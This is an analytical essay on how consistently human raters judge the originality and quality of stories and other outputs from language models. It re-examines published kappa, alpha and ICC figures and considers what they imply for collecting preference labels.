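Chakrabarty and colleagues designed the tests to be added up, and recommend that one expert apply all fourteen to a story. Even the *New Yorker* stories sometimes failed each test, from 5.6 per cent of the time on pacing to 38.9 per cent on character development. Failing one test is therefore weak evidence that a story lacks creativity. The number of tests passed is also more reproducible. One expert's total for a story correlated at 0.69 with another's, which the researchers describe as strong agreement.

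A total should be more reliable than a single answer for the same reason that a panel is more reliable than one judge. The average of three experts' totals would have a reliability of about 0.87 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

But 0.41 is a kappa and 0.69 is a correlation, so part of the rise may come from the change of statistic. Suppose one expert passes four stories on 13, 9, 5 and 3 tests and another passes them on 11, 7, 3 and 1. Their totals correlate perfectly, even though the two experts must disagree on at least two tests for every story. Kappa counts that difference in severity as disagreement. Correlation is more useful for preference pairs, as long as the same expert reads both stories.

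Only three of the fourteen tests are explicitly about originality, which is a more serious problem for a developer who wants to train for it. A conventional story with good pacing, a satisfying ending and well-drawn characters could easily outscore a strange one. The total may also count some judgements more than once. The tests for pacing and for the balance of scene and summary had nearly the same pass rates for every source of stories, and one of the experts remarked that some tests seemed to overlap, though Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't measure this. Their recommendation concerns creativity in the broad sense. The total is a reasonable measure of that, but it would be a poor label for originality.

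It would also be expensive. Each expert reading cost $20 and took about half an hour, so one reading of both stories in 10,000 preference pairs would cost $400,000.

### How much of the agreement comes from telling professionals from machines

A quarter of the stories were *New Yorker* stories by leading professional writers, and the rest were by language models from 2023. If every expert passed all the *New Yorker* stories and failed all the others, kappa would be a perfect 1, but a developer still wouldn't know whether experts agree on which of two machine-written stories is more original.

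The published pass rates make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that experts agree about a story only because of its source. Each source has its own pass rate p on a given test, and apart from that the three experts answer independently, as if each tossed a coin weighted to that rate. With equal numbers of stories from each source, kappa would then be

kappa = Var(p) / (mean p × (1 − mean p))

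The numerator is the variance of the pass rates between sources, and the denominator is the total variance of a yes-or-no answer. On form, the pass rates are 63.9 per cent for the *New Yorker*, 2.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, 8.3 per cent for GPT-4 and 0 per cent for Claude. Their mean is 0.1875 and their variance is 0.069. The total variance is 0.1875 × (1 − 0.1875), or 0.152, so the ratio is 0.069 / 0.152, or 0.45. The observed kappa was 0.41.

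The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for the six tests with an observed kappa of at least 0.40. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not do this calculation.

| Test | *New Yorker* pass rate (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 1.3 (%) | Observed kappa | Kappa from source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality in form | 63.9 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Originality in thought | 91.7 | 2.8 | 44.4 | 19.4 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
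| Originality in theme and content | 75.0 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 11.1 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Perspective and voice | 72.2 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Narrative ending | 91.7 | 8.3 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Subtext (rhetorical complexity) | 88.9 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mean of all fourteen tests | 84.7 | 8.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On average, a story's source can account for nearly all the agreement among the experts. For form and thought, there is little sign that they agreed about which stories from the same source were more original. Most of the effect comes from the gap between professionals and language models, since counting the three models as a single source still gives calculated values of 0.45 for form, 0.38 for thought, and 0.41 for theme and content.

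Theme and content is the clear exception among the originality tests. Its observed kappa is 0.66, of which source accounts for 0.43. The remaining agreement is (0.66 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 40% of the maximum possible after allowing for source. Subtext has the same observed kappa, but source accounts for almost all of it.

These estimates are rough because each pass rate rests on 36 answers about 12 stories. Even if the experts answered independently within each source, chance alone would typically move the observed kappas for the originality tests by 0.05 to 0.07. Chance could therefore explain the shortfalls for form and thought, and there could still be a small amount of real agreement on those tests. The excess of 0.23 for theme and content is too large for this kind of chance variation to explain. But every story from a given source had a different plot, so the experts may have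 been agreeing about which plots were interesting. That agreement would not help with a preference pair, where both stories answer the same prompt.

The same doubt applies to the correlation of 0.69 between totals. Stories from the four sources passed an average of 11.9, 4.2, 3.9 and 1.2 tests. If each expert's totals had a standard deviation of about 2.7 tests within each source, these differences between sources would produce a correlation of roughly 0.69, even if the experts did not agree about which stories from the same source passed more tests. If the standard deviation was larger, the experts must also have agreed about stories from the same source.

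The experts were still making real judgements of quality. They ranked the *New Yorker* story first 89 per cent of the time, and those who explained how they had spotted the machine-written stories mentioned weak endings, empty metaphors and a lack of subtext. But telling those stories from Murakami's is a different judgement from the one a developer needs when both texts come from the same language model.

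*The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which uses these stories and answers along with other datasets, lists a related limitation: the human stories are all highly literary, with no casual or middling writing, so the gap between human and machine writing may look larger than it is. This gap also raises kappa. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding stories by amateurs but decided against it because of the cost, the difficulty of defining an amateur, and the risk that writers hired online would use a language model. They released all 2,016 labels, so anyone can test the estimates above by calculating kappa separately for each source.

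The pass rates also suggest that yes-or-no labels would produce many ties. Across the three language models, the experts gave only four yes answers out of 108 on form. If an expert passes 8.3 per cent of GPT-4's stories, two of its stories chosen at random will get different answers only about 15 per cent of the time. The other pairs are ties, which give a reward model nothing to learn from. Pairs with different answers would make up about 31 per cent for theme and content and 49 per cent for thought, though the experts showed little sign of agreeing on which story should win on thought. Totals would tie less often, which is another reason to use them.

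### Later versions of the tests

Researchers have continued to use the fourteen tests with experts. The reviewers in *NarrativeLoom* (2026), a study of a storytelling system with multiple AI personas, were two screenwriters, a creative producer and a journalist, with 8 to 18 years of writing experience. Other researchers have had to change the tests to suit their material. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) used four lay raters for each of 427 stories and adapted only the four broad dimensions. The original tests were meant for experts reading professionally edited stories of about 1,000 words or more, and several cover things that a shorter story doesn't contain. A developer whose model writes a few paragraphs at a time would have the same difficulty.

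Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, went back to Torrance's four dimensions and wrote twelve questions of their own, three for each. Raters answered on a five-point scale, so this version keeps the idea of splitting creativity up but drops the yes-or-no format. Two annotators first held meetings to align their use of the scale. They then rated 100 short texts by Persian speakers and 100 by GPT-3.5, on love, longing, friendship, hope and despair. The intraclass correlations between the two were:

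| Texts | Originality | Fluency | Flexibility | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| By GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Tourajmehr and colleagues calculated agreement separately for texts by people and texts by GPT-3.5, so differences between the two sources can't have raised it. This makes the 0.70 better evidence than the TTCW figures that raters can agree about the originality of texts from one language model. If the 0.70 describes the average of the two annotators, the figure for a single annotator would be about 0.54. But the texts were very short, and one of the originality questions was whether the text contained a simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole. Two people who have practised together can probably agree about that without sharing a deeper sense of what is original.

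In *CLIN*, which drew its texts from the same Persian collection, ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.58 with originality and 0.57 with attractiveness, but only at 0.29 with fluency and 0.25 with elaboration. Splitting creativity up therefore seems to separate qualities that readers can tell apart. But these readers' overall judgements followed some of the qualities much more closely than others, which is a reason to be cautious about adding them together with equal weight, as the TTCW does. The TTCW defines fluency and elaboration differently, though, so the weights for short stories could also be different.

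Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were more selective in choosing tests for *CreativityPrism*, a benchmark that measures the creativity of language models on eight tasks. One task uses the TTCW with a model judge in place of the experts. They kept a TTCW test only if its published kappa was at least 0.4 and the model judge passed a separate check against the experts' answers. Five tests met both requirements: the three originality tests, the perspective and voice test, and the narrative ending test. The subtext test easily met the kappa requirement, so the model judge presumably failed the check on it.

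Requiring a minimum level of agreement is sensible, but the kappas Hou and colleagues used come from all 48 stories, including the professional ones, and their benchmark scores only stories by language models. For stories by the three original models, the source calculation gives a kappa of 0.03 for form, 0.17 for thought and 0.07 for theme and content. The experts might have agreed more than that about the model-written stories, but the published kappas don't show it. The cut-off also relied on smaller differences than the data can support. Hou and colleagues kept originality in thought, with a kappa of 0.40, but dropped pacing and surprising turns, with 0.39.

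For another task in the benchmark, Hou and colleagues collected their own ratings from computer scientists, who scored 42 language-model answers to questions in the style of Torrance's original tests, such as what would happen if people could no longer sleep. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.43 for fluency, 0.42 for flexibility and 0.45 for elaboration. The kappa for originality was below 0.4, and they dropped that criterion. They had already removed the story-writing questions because their annotators found them too subjective.

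## The view that ratings of model outputs are too inconsistent to use

The trouble Hou and colleagues had with originality could lead a developer to the broader conclusion that people disagree too much about the originality of model-written text for their ratings to be useful as labels. The high agreement in the psychology literature doesn't rule this out, since many of those judges rated work by people of very different abilities. Ratings of the originality of model-written stories were close to random in at least one recent study, but raters of model outputs agreed well in others. How much a developer should worry depends on why the results differ.

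### Near-chance agreement on the originality of stories

In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models write worse stories when a user reveals the requirements one at a time instead of all at once. They used six fairly small, downloadable models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Other language models did most of the scoring, but three volunteers also read 50 pairs of stories. The same model wrote both stories in a pair from the same brief, which it received whole for one story and in pieces for the other. The volunteers shared a rubric, didn't know which story was which, and scored all 100 stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

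| Quality | Krippendorff's alpha | Identical scores (%) | Average gap between two raters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 0.232 | 39.0 | 0.84 |
| Effectiveness in its genre | 0.213 | 32.7 | 0.93 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.201 | 34.0 | 0.93 |
| Characterisation | 0.077 | 31.3 | 1.06 |
| Originality | 0.036 | 30.3 | 1.05 |

None of these figures is good, and the one for originality is very low. An alpha of 0.036 means that the volunteers' disagreement was 96 per cent of what chance alone would produce. If alpha behaves like a single-rater ICC, which is roughly true for scores on a scale, the average of the three volunteers' originality ratings has a reliability of 0.10. To reach a pooled reliability of 0.80, a developer would need more than 100 such raters for originality and 14 for craft.

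The true figure may be somewhat better than 0.036. With 100 stories and three raters, the standard error is about 0.06, so the data are compatible with an alpha anywhere from zero to 0.15. Differences in severity may also have lowered alpha. An alpha of 0.036 implies a reliability of about 0.10 for the average of three volunteers' scores. A measure can't be expected to correlate with anything at more than the square root of its reliability, which here is 0.32, yet the volunteers' average originality scores correlated at 0.44 with a model judge's scores. That correlation needs a reliability of at least 0.19 for the average, or about 0.07 for one volunteer, which is twice the published figure but still very low.

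Singh and colleagues still recommend their benchmark for comparing groups of stories, but not for certifying the quality of a single one. Averaged over the 50 pairs, stories written from the whole brief scored 0.53 points higher for structure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.74. For originality the difference was 0.19 points, and the interval just included zero. The recommendation is sensible, but it is little help to a developer, whose reward model has to learn from labels on individual pairs.

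### Professional writers marking novel expressions

Professional writers may not be much more consistent when judging novelty alone. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 of them to read passages of about 400 words, half from fiction in the *New Yorker* and half by language models. Three writers read each passage in the main study. They judged whether phrases the researchers had highlighted made sense on their own, fitted their context, and were unusual, surprising or otherwise original. One writer found "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative. In a later batch, a GPT-5 phrase about "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was judged not to fit its context, though another reader might enjoy it.

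Agreement on novelty averaged 0.78, which looks high. But Saakyan and colleagues used a free-marginal kappa, which assumes that two people answering at random would agree half the time. On that assumption, 0.78 corresponds to 89 per cent agreement. The writers called only 7 per cent of expressions novel, however, and two people who each say yes 7 per cent of the time at random will agree 87 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa would therefore be roughly

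(0.89 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.15

Saakyan and colleagues chose their statistic because ordinary kappa can be very low when a label is rare, even if raters nearly always give the same answer. That is a fair defence, and the writers did agree that most expressions were not novel. But a developer who wants to reward novelty needs them to agree on which expressions are novel, and another published result suggests that they rarely did. Among the quarter of expressions whose wording was rarest in the models' training data, 9 per cent of the writers' verdicts were "creative" (novel, sensible and fitting), and 21 per cent of the expressions received at least one such verdict. If the same number of "creative" verdicts had been assigned at random, about 23 per cent of the expressions would have received one.

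### Studies in which raters agreed

Raters have agreed much more closely on short ideas. Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, collected unusual uses for a book, a fork and a tin can from 42 students and from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Two trained judges followed a written protocol and scored each use from 1 to 5 for originality, utility and surprise, without knowing whether a student or GPT-3 had suggested it. The researchers checked agreement on about a tenth of the 1,656 answers. Removing invalid and incomplete answers raised the ICC from 0.57 to 0.78 for originality, from 0.67 to 0.79 for surprise, and from 0.68 to 0.70 for utility.

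The students' answers were only slightly more original on average than GPT-3's, so very little of this agreement can come from telling people and machines apart, which was the problem with the TTCW stories. Stevenson and colleagues don't say whether the ICC is for one judge or for the average of the two. If it is for the average, 0.78 implies 0.64 for one judge, which is still good.

In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) trained a language model to write more varied text and asked three students to compare it with the original model. For each prompt, the students saw five very short stories from each model side by side and chose which set was more creative, which was more diverse and which was of higher quality. On the 14 prompts that all three students judged, Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two raters, was 0.72 for creativity, 0.42 for diversity and −0.17 for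 quality. The negative value means that the students agreed on quality less often than they would have by chance. Sahu and colleagues left the quality judgements out of their results.

Readers have also agreed well when comparing full stories, though about which story they preferred overall rather than which was more original. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write better fiction. Three professionals with experience of creative writing then compared its stories with those of the untrained version on 500 prompts. Any two readers preferred the same story in 76.8 to 84.8 per cent of pairs, and all three agreed in 70.8 per cent. The readers also chose the more creative story and the more interesting and original one, but Motwani and colleagues published no agreement figures for those choices.

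Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied judgments of images rather than text in *CREward*. Five people with design training compared pairs of generated images of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases, and the researchers turned each person's choices into a ranking of 25 images per object. The rankings for overall creativity had an average correlation of 0.65.

| Source | Material | Raters | Items for agreement | Question | Statistic | Value |
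|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Stories by six small models | 3 volunteers | 100 stories | Originality, 1–5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.036 |
| Singh and colleagues | The same stories | The same 3 | 100 stories | Craft, 1–5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.232 |
| Singh and colleagues | The same stories | The same 3 | 100 stories | Structure, 1–5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.201 |
| Saakyan and colleagues | Expressions in human and model fiction | 26 professional writers, usually 3 per passage | 10 batches of 10 passages | Novel or not | Free-marginal kappa | 0.78 (Fleiss' kappa about 0.15) |
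| Stevenson and colleagues | Unusual uses by students and GPT-3 | 2 trained judges | About 10% of 1,656 | Originality, 1–5 | ICC | 0.57; 0.78 without invalid answers |
| Tourajmehr and colleagues | Short Persian texts by GPT-3.5 | 2 annotators who had practised together | 100 texts | Originality, 1–5 | ICC | 0.70 |
| Sahu and colleagues | Sets of five very short stories | 3 students | 14 prompts | More creative set | Cohen's kappa | 0.72 |
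| Motwani and colleagues | Stories by a model before and after training | 3 professionals | 500 pairs | Better story overall | Fleiss' kappa | 0.548 |
| Han and colleagues | Generated images | 5 people with design training | 25 images for each of 5 objects | More creative image | Rank correlation | 0.65 |

These statistics aren't interchangeable, but no conversion between them would eliminate a gap as wide as 0.036 to 0.78. The studies also differ in so many ways that the table can't show which difference matters.

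### The spread of the material

The narrower the spread of the material, the lower the ICC, and the drop can be steep. Suppose the true originality of a set of stories has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the error in each rating also has a standard deviation of 1 point. The single-rater ICC is then

1² / (1² + 1²) = 0.50

Now give the same raters a set of stories whose true originality has a standard deviation of half a point:

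0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20

The raters are as careful as before, but the developer now needs 16 of them instead of 4 to reach a pooled reliability of 0.80.

This arithmetic doesn't show how much of the poor agreement on model-written stories comes from a narrow spread, but figures published by Singh and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If scores follow a bell curve, dividing the average gap between two raters by 1.13 gives the standard deviation of the error in one rating. Combining that result with alpha gives the standard deviation of the agreed differences between stories.

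| Quality | Error in one rating (SD, points) | Shared differences between stories (SD, points) |
|---|---|---|
| Craft | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Originality | 0.93 | 0.18 |

Ratings of originality contained about a quarter more error than ratings of craft, and their shared differences were less than half as large. Alpha for originality was 0.036. It would have been about 0.06 if only the error had matched craft's, and about 0.16 if only the shared differences had. On this estimate, the small shared differences are the main reason alpha was lower for originality than for craft.

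The stories may really have been alike. One brief in the benchmark asks for a story about an android on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive, and specifies the twist, the final scene, the use of "you" throughout and one phrase that must appear. Two stories that follow such a brief have little room to differ in their ideas. However, shared differences, which are those a very large panel would also find, would also be small if readers had no common idea of originality and their opinions cancelled out. The volunteers' scores are consistent with either explanation. To learn more, a researcher could add a few stories that are plainly bizarre or plainly conventional. If agreement rose sharply, the first stories were probably too similar, but if it hardly changed, the readers probably had different ideas of originality.

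Spread alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between these volunteers and the experts who judged human writing. One expert's ratings of the creativity of short stories had a reliability of about 0.55. For that to fall to 0.036 with no change in rater error, the standard deviation of the stories' creativity would have to shrink to about a sixth of its size. A difference in expertise could well explain the rest. One student's ratings of short fiction had a reliability of only about 0.10, and for that to fall to 0.036, the standard deviation would have to shrink to a little under 60 per cent of its size, which is much more believable. Singh and colleagues don't describe their volunteers' backgrounds, so the explanation based on expertise is conjecture.

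### Comparisons between unlike systems

Raters agree more often when the texts they compare differ more in originality. In the worked example, the ICC is 0.50. At that level, two raters will choose the same story about 54 per cent of the time if the stories are half a standard deviation apart in true originality, and about 86 per cent of the time if they are two standard deviations apart.

Researchers testing a new training method compare one system with another, and the difference can be obvious. When Sahu and colleagues asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, four of the original model's five stories began "I woke up to an eerie silence". A student who saw all five together would notice the repetition at once. The students' kappa of 0.72 therefore describes judgements about sets of stories, and it doesn't show that they would agree on which of two individual stories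 was more original.

Han and colleagues built a wide contrast into their set of 25 images per object. They hand-picked 20 for varied creativity and generated the other five as deliberately ordinary examples, with prompts such as "a chair". If all five annotators had put the ordinary images at the bottom and ordered the other 20 at random, their rankings would still have correlated at 0.48. The observed correlation was higher, at 0.65, but if every annotator did put the ordinary images at the bottom, the correlation among the other 20 would be only about 0.33.

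The result from Motwani and colleagues is harder to dismiss in this way. Their readers chose the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time. Two people who each favoured it that often, but otherwise chose at random, would agree on 58 per cent of pairs. These readers agreed on about 80 per cent, so they must have been responding to the particular stories as well as to the systems. The published kappa of 0.548 is close to what those two percentages give, so it seems to correct for the general preference already. This result is the best evidence in these studies that people can agree about pairs of full-length stories from similar models, at least when asked which one they prefer.

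The direct test would be to vary the similarity of the systems while keeping the raters and the question the same, and none of the studies did this. Singh and colleagues used pairs in which one model answered the same brief twice. Those pairs are the closest to what a developer would usually collect, and raters agreed least about originality on them.

### Scores and choices

Han and colleagues asked annotators for choices instead of absolute scores because, they argue, even one annotator's scores can be inconsistent. Many researchers share this belief. Choices do at least remove differences in how harshly annotators score, but Han and colleagues did not also collect scores, so they could not check whether choices were more consistent.

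Singh and colleagues came closer to a test. Besides the scores, they collected choices on a separate set of 30 pairs, judged for overall writing quality and for following the brief. But only one person judged each pair, so agreement between people can't be calculated.

In theory, changing the format should not raise agreement by itself once severity is gone. Suppose the scores of two raters correlate at r across a set of texts, and the scores follow a bell curve. If the raters then choose between texts paired at random, and their choices match their scores, the share of pairs on which they agree is

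agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An r of 0.50 gives 67 per cent agreement, or a kappa of 0.33. An r of 0.20 gives 56 per cent, or a kappa of 0.13. Kappa is lower than r because a choice records which text is better but not by how much, and raters often disagree about texts that are nearly equal. A kappa of 0.33 for choices may therefore reflect the same underlying agreement as an ICC of 0.50 for scores. Readers who compare the figures in a table like the one above will tend to underrate the studies that used choices.

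Applying the formula in reverse to the professional readers' 80 per cent agreement gives an r of about 0.8, or about 0.75 after allowing for their general preference for the trained model. This is well above the r of about 0.55 for one expert scoring the creativity of short fiction. The difference may arise because people judge more consistently when they have to choose, because many of these pairs contained one clearly weaker story, or because readers agree more about which story they like than about which is more creative. Seeing two stories together probably doesn't explain the difference on its own, because the volunteers who scored originality also saw both stories of each pair together.

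A developer could use a small study to find out whether asking for choices instead of scores improves agreement. Six people would each score 100 stories and, some weeks later, choose between pairs of the same stories. The developer would then use the scores to predict how often the choices should agree. Any agreement beyond that prediction would be a real benefit of asking for choices.

### Vague questions and long texts

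The results for unusual uses come close to testing whether an unclear question lowers agreement. When Stevenson and colleagues removed the invalid and incomplete answers, which were only about 6 per cent of the full set, the ICC for originality rose from 0.57 to 0.78. If both judges had given the bad answers the lowest score, removing them would have narrowed the spread and probably lowered the ICC, so the judges must have scored some of them very differently. An answer that makes no sense is unusual, so one judge might give it a 5 for originality and the other a 1. The ICC for utility, where nonsense has an obvious score, barely changed. Rating instructions should therefore say how to score incoherent text, which a language model pushed toward originality may well produce.

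Agreement on creativity can also suffer when raters weigh originality and usefulness differently. In the same study, the two qualities had a correlation of −0.56 in the students' answers and −0.61 in GPT-3's. The more original an answer was, the less useful it tended to be. Imagine two raters who agree perfectly about the originality and the usefulness of every answer and make no errors at all. One gives originality a weight of 0.7 and usefulness 0.3, and the other does the reverse. With a correlation of −0.6 between the two qualities, the raters' creativity scores would correlate at only

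(0.42 − 0.6 × 0.58) / (0.58 − 0.6 × 0.42) = 0.22

A rating scale for originality alone would avoid this problem. The two qualities may conflict less in stories, and if so, different weights would be less of a problem there.

Sahu and colleagues similarly suggest that their students agreed less about diversity than about creativity because diversity covers wording, plot and meaning, while the guidelines presented creativity as a single judgement. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and with 14 prompts the difference in agreement could be chance.

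Changing only the question can change agreement a good deal. The annotators of the images agreed more about creative shape (0.71) than about creative surface texture (0.46). Texture may have been the vaguer question, or the images may have varied less in texture. People can also agree about a quality that is hard to define. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* tested how well one language model could convey a concept to another through labelled examples. Some concepts, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to be too hard even for much larger models. Yet people agreed moderately or highly about 76 per cent of the concepts that the models struggled with. So a definition may improve agreement, as it would have with the invalid uses for a fork, but poor agreement doesn't prove that a definition is missing.

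Text length is another popular explanation, but it has less support. It fits the contrast between 0.78 for ideas of a few words and 0.036 for stories, and Dumas and colleagues found more disagreement about children's longer answers. But the professional writers who marked expressions apparently agreed little about which ones were novel, even though the expressions were very short, while the professional readers agreed well about whole stories. Researchers could isolate the effect of length by asking some readers to rate only the opening paragraph of each story and others to rate the whole story, but none of the studies in the table did this.

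### Small samples

Some of the differences may be due to chance. In the study by Sahu and colleagues, all three students judged only 14 prompts. If their choices split about 70 to 30 between the two models, as they did overall, one changed answer would move the kappa for a pair of students by about 0.17. The published 0.72 could easily have been 0.5 or 0.9. The −0.17 for quality is just as uncertain, and Sahu and colleagues suggest that the small sample may explain it. These figures therefore don't establish that students can agree about creativity but not about quality.

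The highest and lowest results are more precise. With about 165 answers and two judges, the ICC of 0.78 for unusual uses has a standard error of roughly 0.03. For the 100 stories, where alpha was 0.036, the true value is very unlikely to be above 0.2. Both samples were large enough for their own tasks, but they can't support a general figure for "the originality of model outputs", because each covered one kind of text and used only two or three raters. A different three volunteers might have shared a clearer idea of originality, and the standard error doesn't account for that.

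A developer is better off measuring agreement on the texts and raters that the project will use. If the true reliability is around 0.2, three people would each have to rate about 170 stories to estimate it to within 0.1 either way. Those 500 or so ratings are a small expense compared with tens of thousands of labels. The stories should come from the model in training, with at least two for each prompt, so that the developer can calculate agreement within prompts, because the preference pairs will compare stories written for the same prompt. Six raters would cost twice as much as three, but would let the developer check whether the result depends on who does the rating.

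## The view that disagreement reflects taste rather than error

Two careful readers can disagree about a story without either being wrong. One might enjoy a strange narrator whom the other finds tiresome, and both would give the same answer next month. People who hold this view, sometimes called perspectivism, don't take low agreement in a pilot study as proof that the raters were careless or the labels are bad. They want developers to record the disagreement and study it.

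### What makes a label correct

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise and signal. Noise comes from inattention, unclear instructions or administrative mistakes, and a developer can reduce it by correcting the mistakes or improving the instructions. Signal arises when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to do the task, so better instructions won't remove it.

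*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and what the rater really thinks. By that definition, someone with unusual taste who reports it honestly has made no error. The label error rate instead compares each label with the order that a very large panel would give, so the same honest label counts as wrong whenever most people would choose the other story. Whether taste is a problem for a developer depends largely on which standard the project needs.

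People who judge creative work often say they rely on taste. Evaluators in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), which covers design work such as app mock-ups, agreed more about whether an output followed its prompt than about its visual appeal. One evaluator described judging by "personal opinion and taste of what looks the best in my eyes". The taste view predicts lower agreement on visual appeal, but visual appeal is also a vaguer question than whether an output followed its prompt, and that alone could lower agreement.

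### Readers modelled one at a time

If readers have stable tastes, a model should be able to learn each reader's taste from their past choices. *The Reader is the Metric* applies this idea to 101 readers and 1,471 stories from five published datasets, including the TTCW stories. The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, emotional tone and how predictable the words were to a small language model. They added up the scores each reader had given each story and paired stories with different totals. For each reader, they then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the preferred story in each pair from the differences in features. They used each feature's contribution to the forest's predictions as a profile of the reader.

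The researchers sorted the profiles into two clusters without using information about who the readers were. One cluster consisted mainly of business students and crowd workers, and the other mainly of critics and professional writers. Creative writing students fell into both. Sentence length and complexity, range of vocabulary and ease of reading had more weight in the lay readers' profiles, while the variety of themes, the rhythm of sentences, the range of rhetorical devices and the emotional tone had more weight in the experts'.

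The match with expertise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts and the lay readers read different stories. The business students rated film synopses of about 80 words. The critics and writers rated either the TTCW stories or longer synopses by the fiction writer Patricio Pron and GPT-4. In the TTCW data, the experts favoured a machine-written story in only 2.16 per cent of comparisons. A forest trained on such choices will give weight to any feature that separates *New Yorker* fiction from machine fiction, even if the experts didn't base their choices on it. Emotional tone is one such feature. On a scale where higher means more positive, it averaged 0.74 in GPT-3.5's stories and −0.12 in the professional ones. Business students might have produced a similar profile if they had read those stories.

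Both clusters gave similar weight to word predictability, the closest of the 17 features to originality. Perhaps experts and lay readers differ less about originality than about style. But the weights don't show whether readers preferred predictable or surprising text, so the two groups could have opposite preferences. The measure is also a sum over all the words in a story, so it partly reflects length.

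### Twenty-five opinions on each response

Many preference datasets have three or fewer labels per item, too few to distinguish one dissenter from a large minority. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 per item. The prompts were 50 of the roughly 26,000 open-ended requests to chatbots in their Infinity-Chat dataset. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the two responses in each of 10 pairs, for a total of 31,250 annotations. All the judgments were of overall quality, not originality.

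Jiang and colleagues measured the spread of opinion with Shannon entropy. On a five-point scale, entropy is zero if everyone gives the same score and 2.32 bits, its maximum, if the scores are spread evenly. Entropy tended to be high for the comparisons, and for some pairs every option had nearly equal support. The ratings showed a similar trend.

Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The correlations were substantially lower for responses that people disagreed about and for responses of similar average quality. They argue that current models score responses by a single notion of quality. A reward model may give very different scores to two responses that people like equally well on average, and training would then push the language model toward one of them for no good reason.

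However, the fall in correlation is partly due to arithmetic. A response that receives each score from 1 to 5 equally often has an average of 3, so the most contested responses have averages near the middle of the scale. This leaves little variation for a reward model to predict. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they selected contested responses in other ways, but any selection for disagreement probably has some of this effect. A better test would compare contested and uncontested responses whose averages vary equally.

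Wide disagreement also doesn't prove that tastes differ, since raters may be choosing between very similar answers. When Jiang and colleagues had language models answer the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity between one model's answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, on a measure where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Across 25 models, most metaphors about time were versions of "time is a river". People choosing between two nearly identical river metaphors will split about evenly even if their tastes are the same.

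### Expert and lay readers on the same texts

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) gave experts and lay readers the same texts, which removes the main weakness of the reader profiles. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate programmes in creative writing, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. This method, in-context imitation, relies on examples in the prompt rather than further training. For 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's books.

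Each pair contained a human passage and a machine passage with the same content. Three of the writers and five lay readers chose the one they thought was better written, without knowing the source, and the majority in each group decided the result. No writer judged their own work.

| Machine text | Pairs | Experts preferred the human text (% of pairs) | Lay readers preferred the human text (% of pairs) |
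|---|---|---|---|
| In-context imitation | 150 | 82.7 | 44.0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 90 | 37.8 | 31.1 |

With in-context imitation, the experts chose the human text in 124 of the 150 pairs and the lay readers in 66, so using one group's majority labels instead of the other's would have changed at least 58 labels. A reward model trained on the experts' labels would learn to favour the human passages, while one trained on the lay readers' labels would learn little about the difference between those passages and the imitations, because the lay readers chose the human text 44.0 per cent of the time, which is within the range that chance could produce if they had no preference.

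After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine text, the experts in 62.2 per cent of pairs and the lay readers in 68.9 per cent. The experts evidently had no fixed preference for human writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had let the experts recognise machine prose. The two conditions also differ in other ways, since the fine-tuning condition included only one model and 30 of the authors.

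The lay readers agreed little with each other, so their differences with the experts don't show that lay readers share a taste of their own. Kappas on writing quality were 0.07 to 0.22 among lay readers and 0.41 to 0.67 among experts. If kappa is treated as a single-rater reliability, which is only approximately right, the combined vote of five lay readers had a reliability of 0.27 to 0.59, and that of three experts 0.68 to 0.86.

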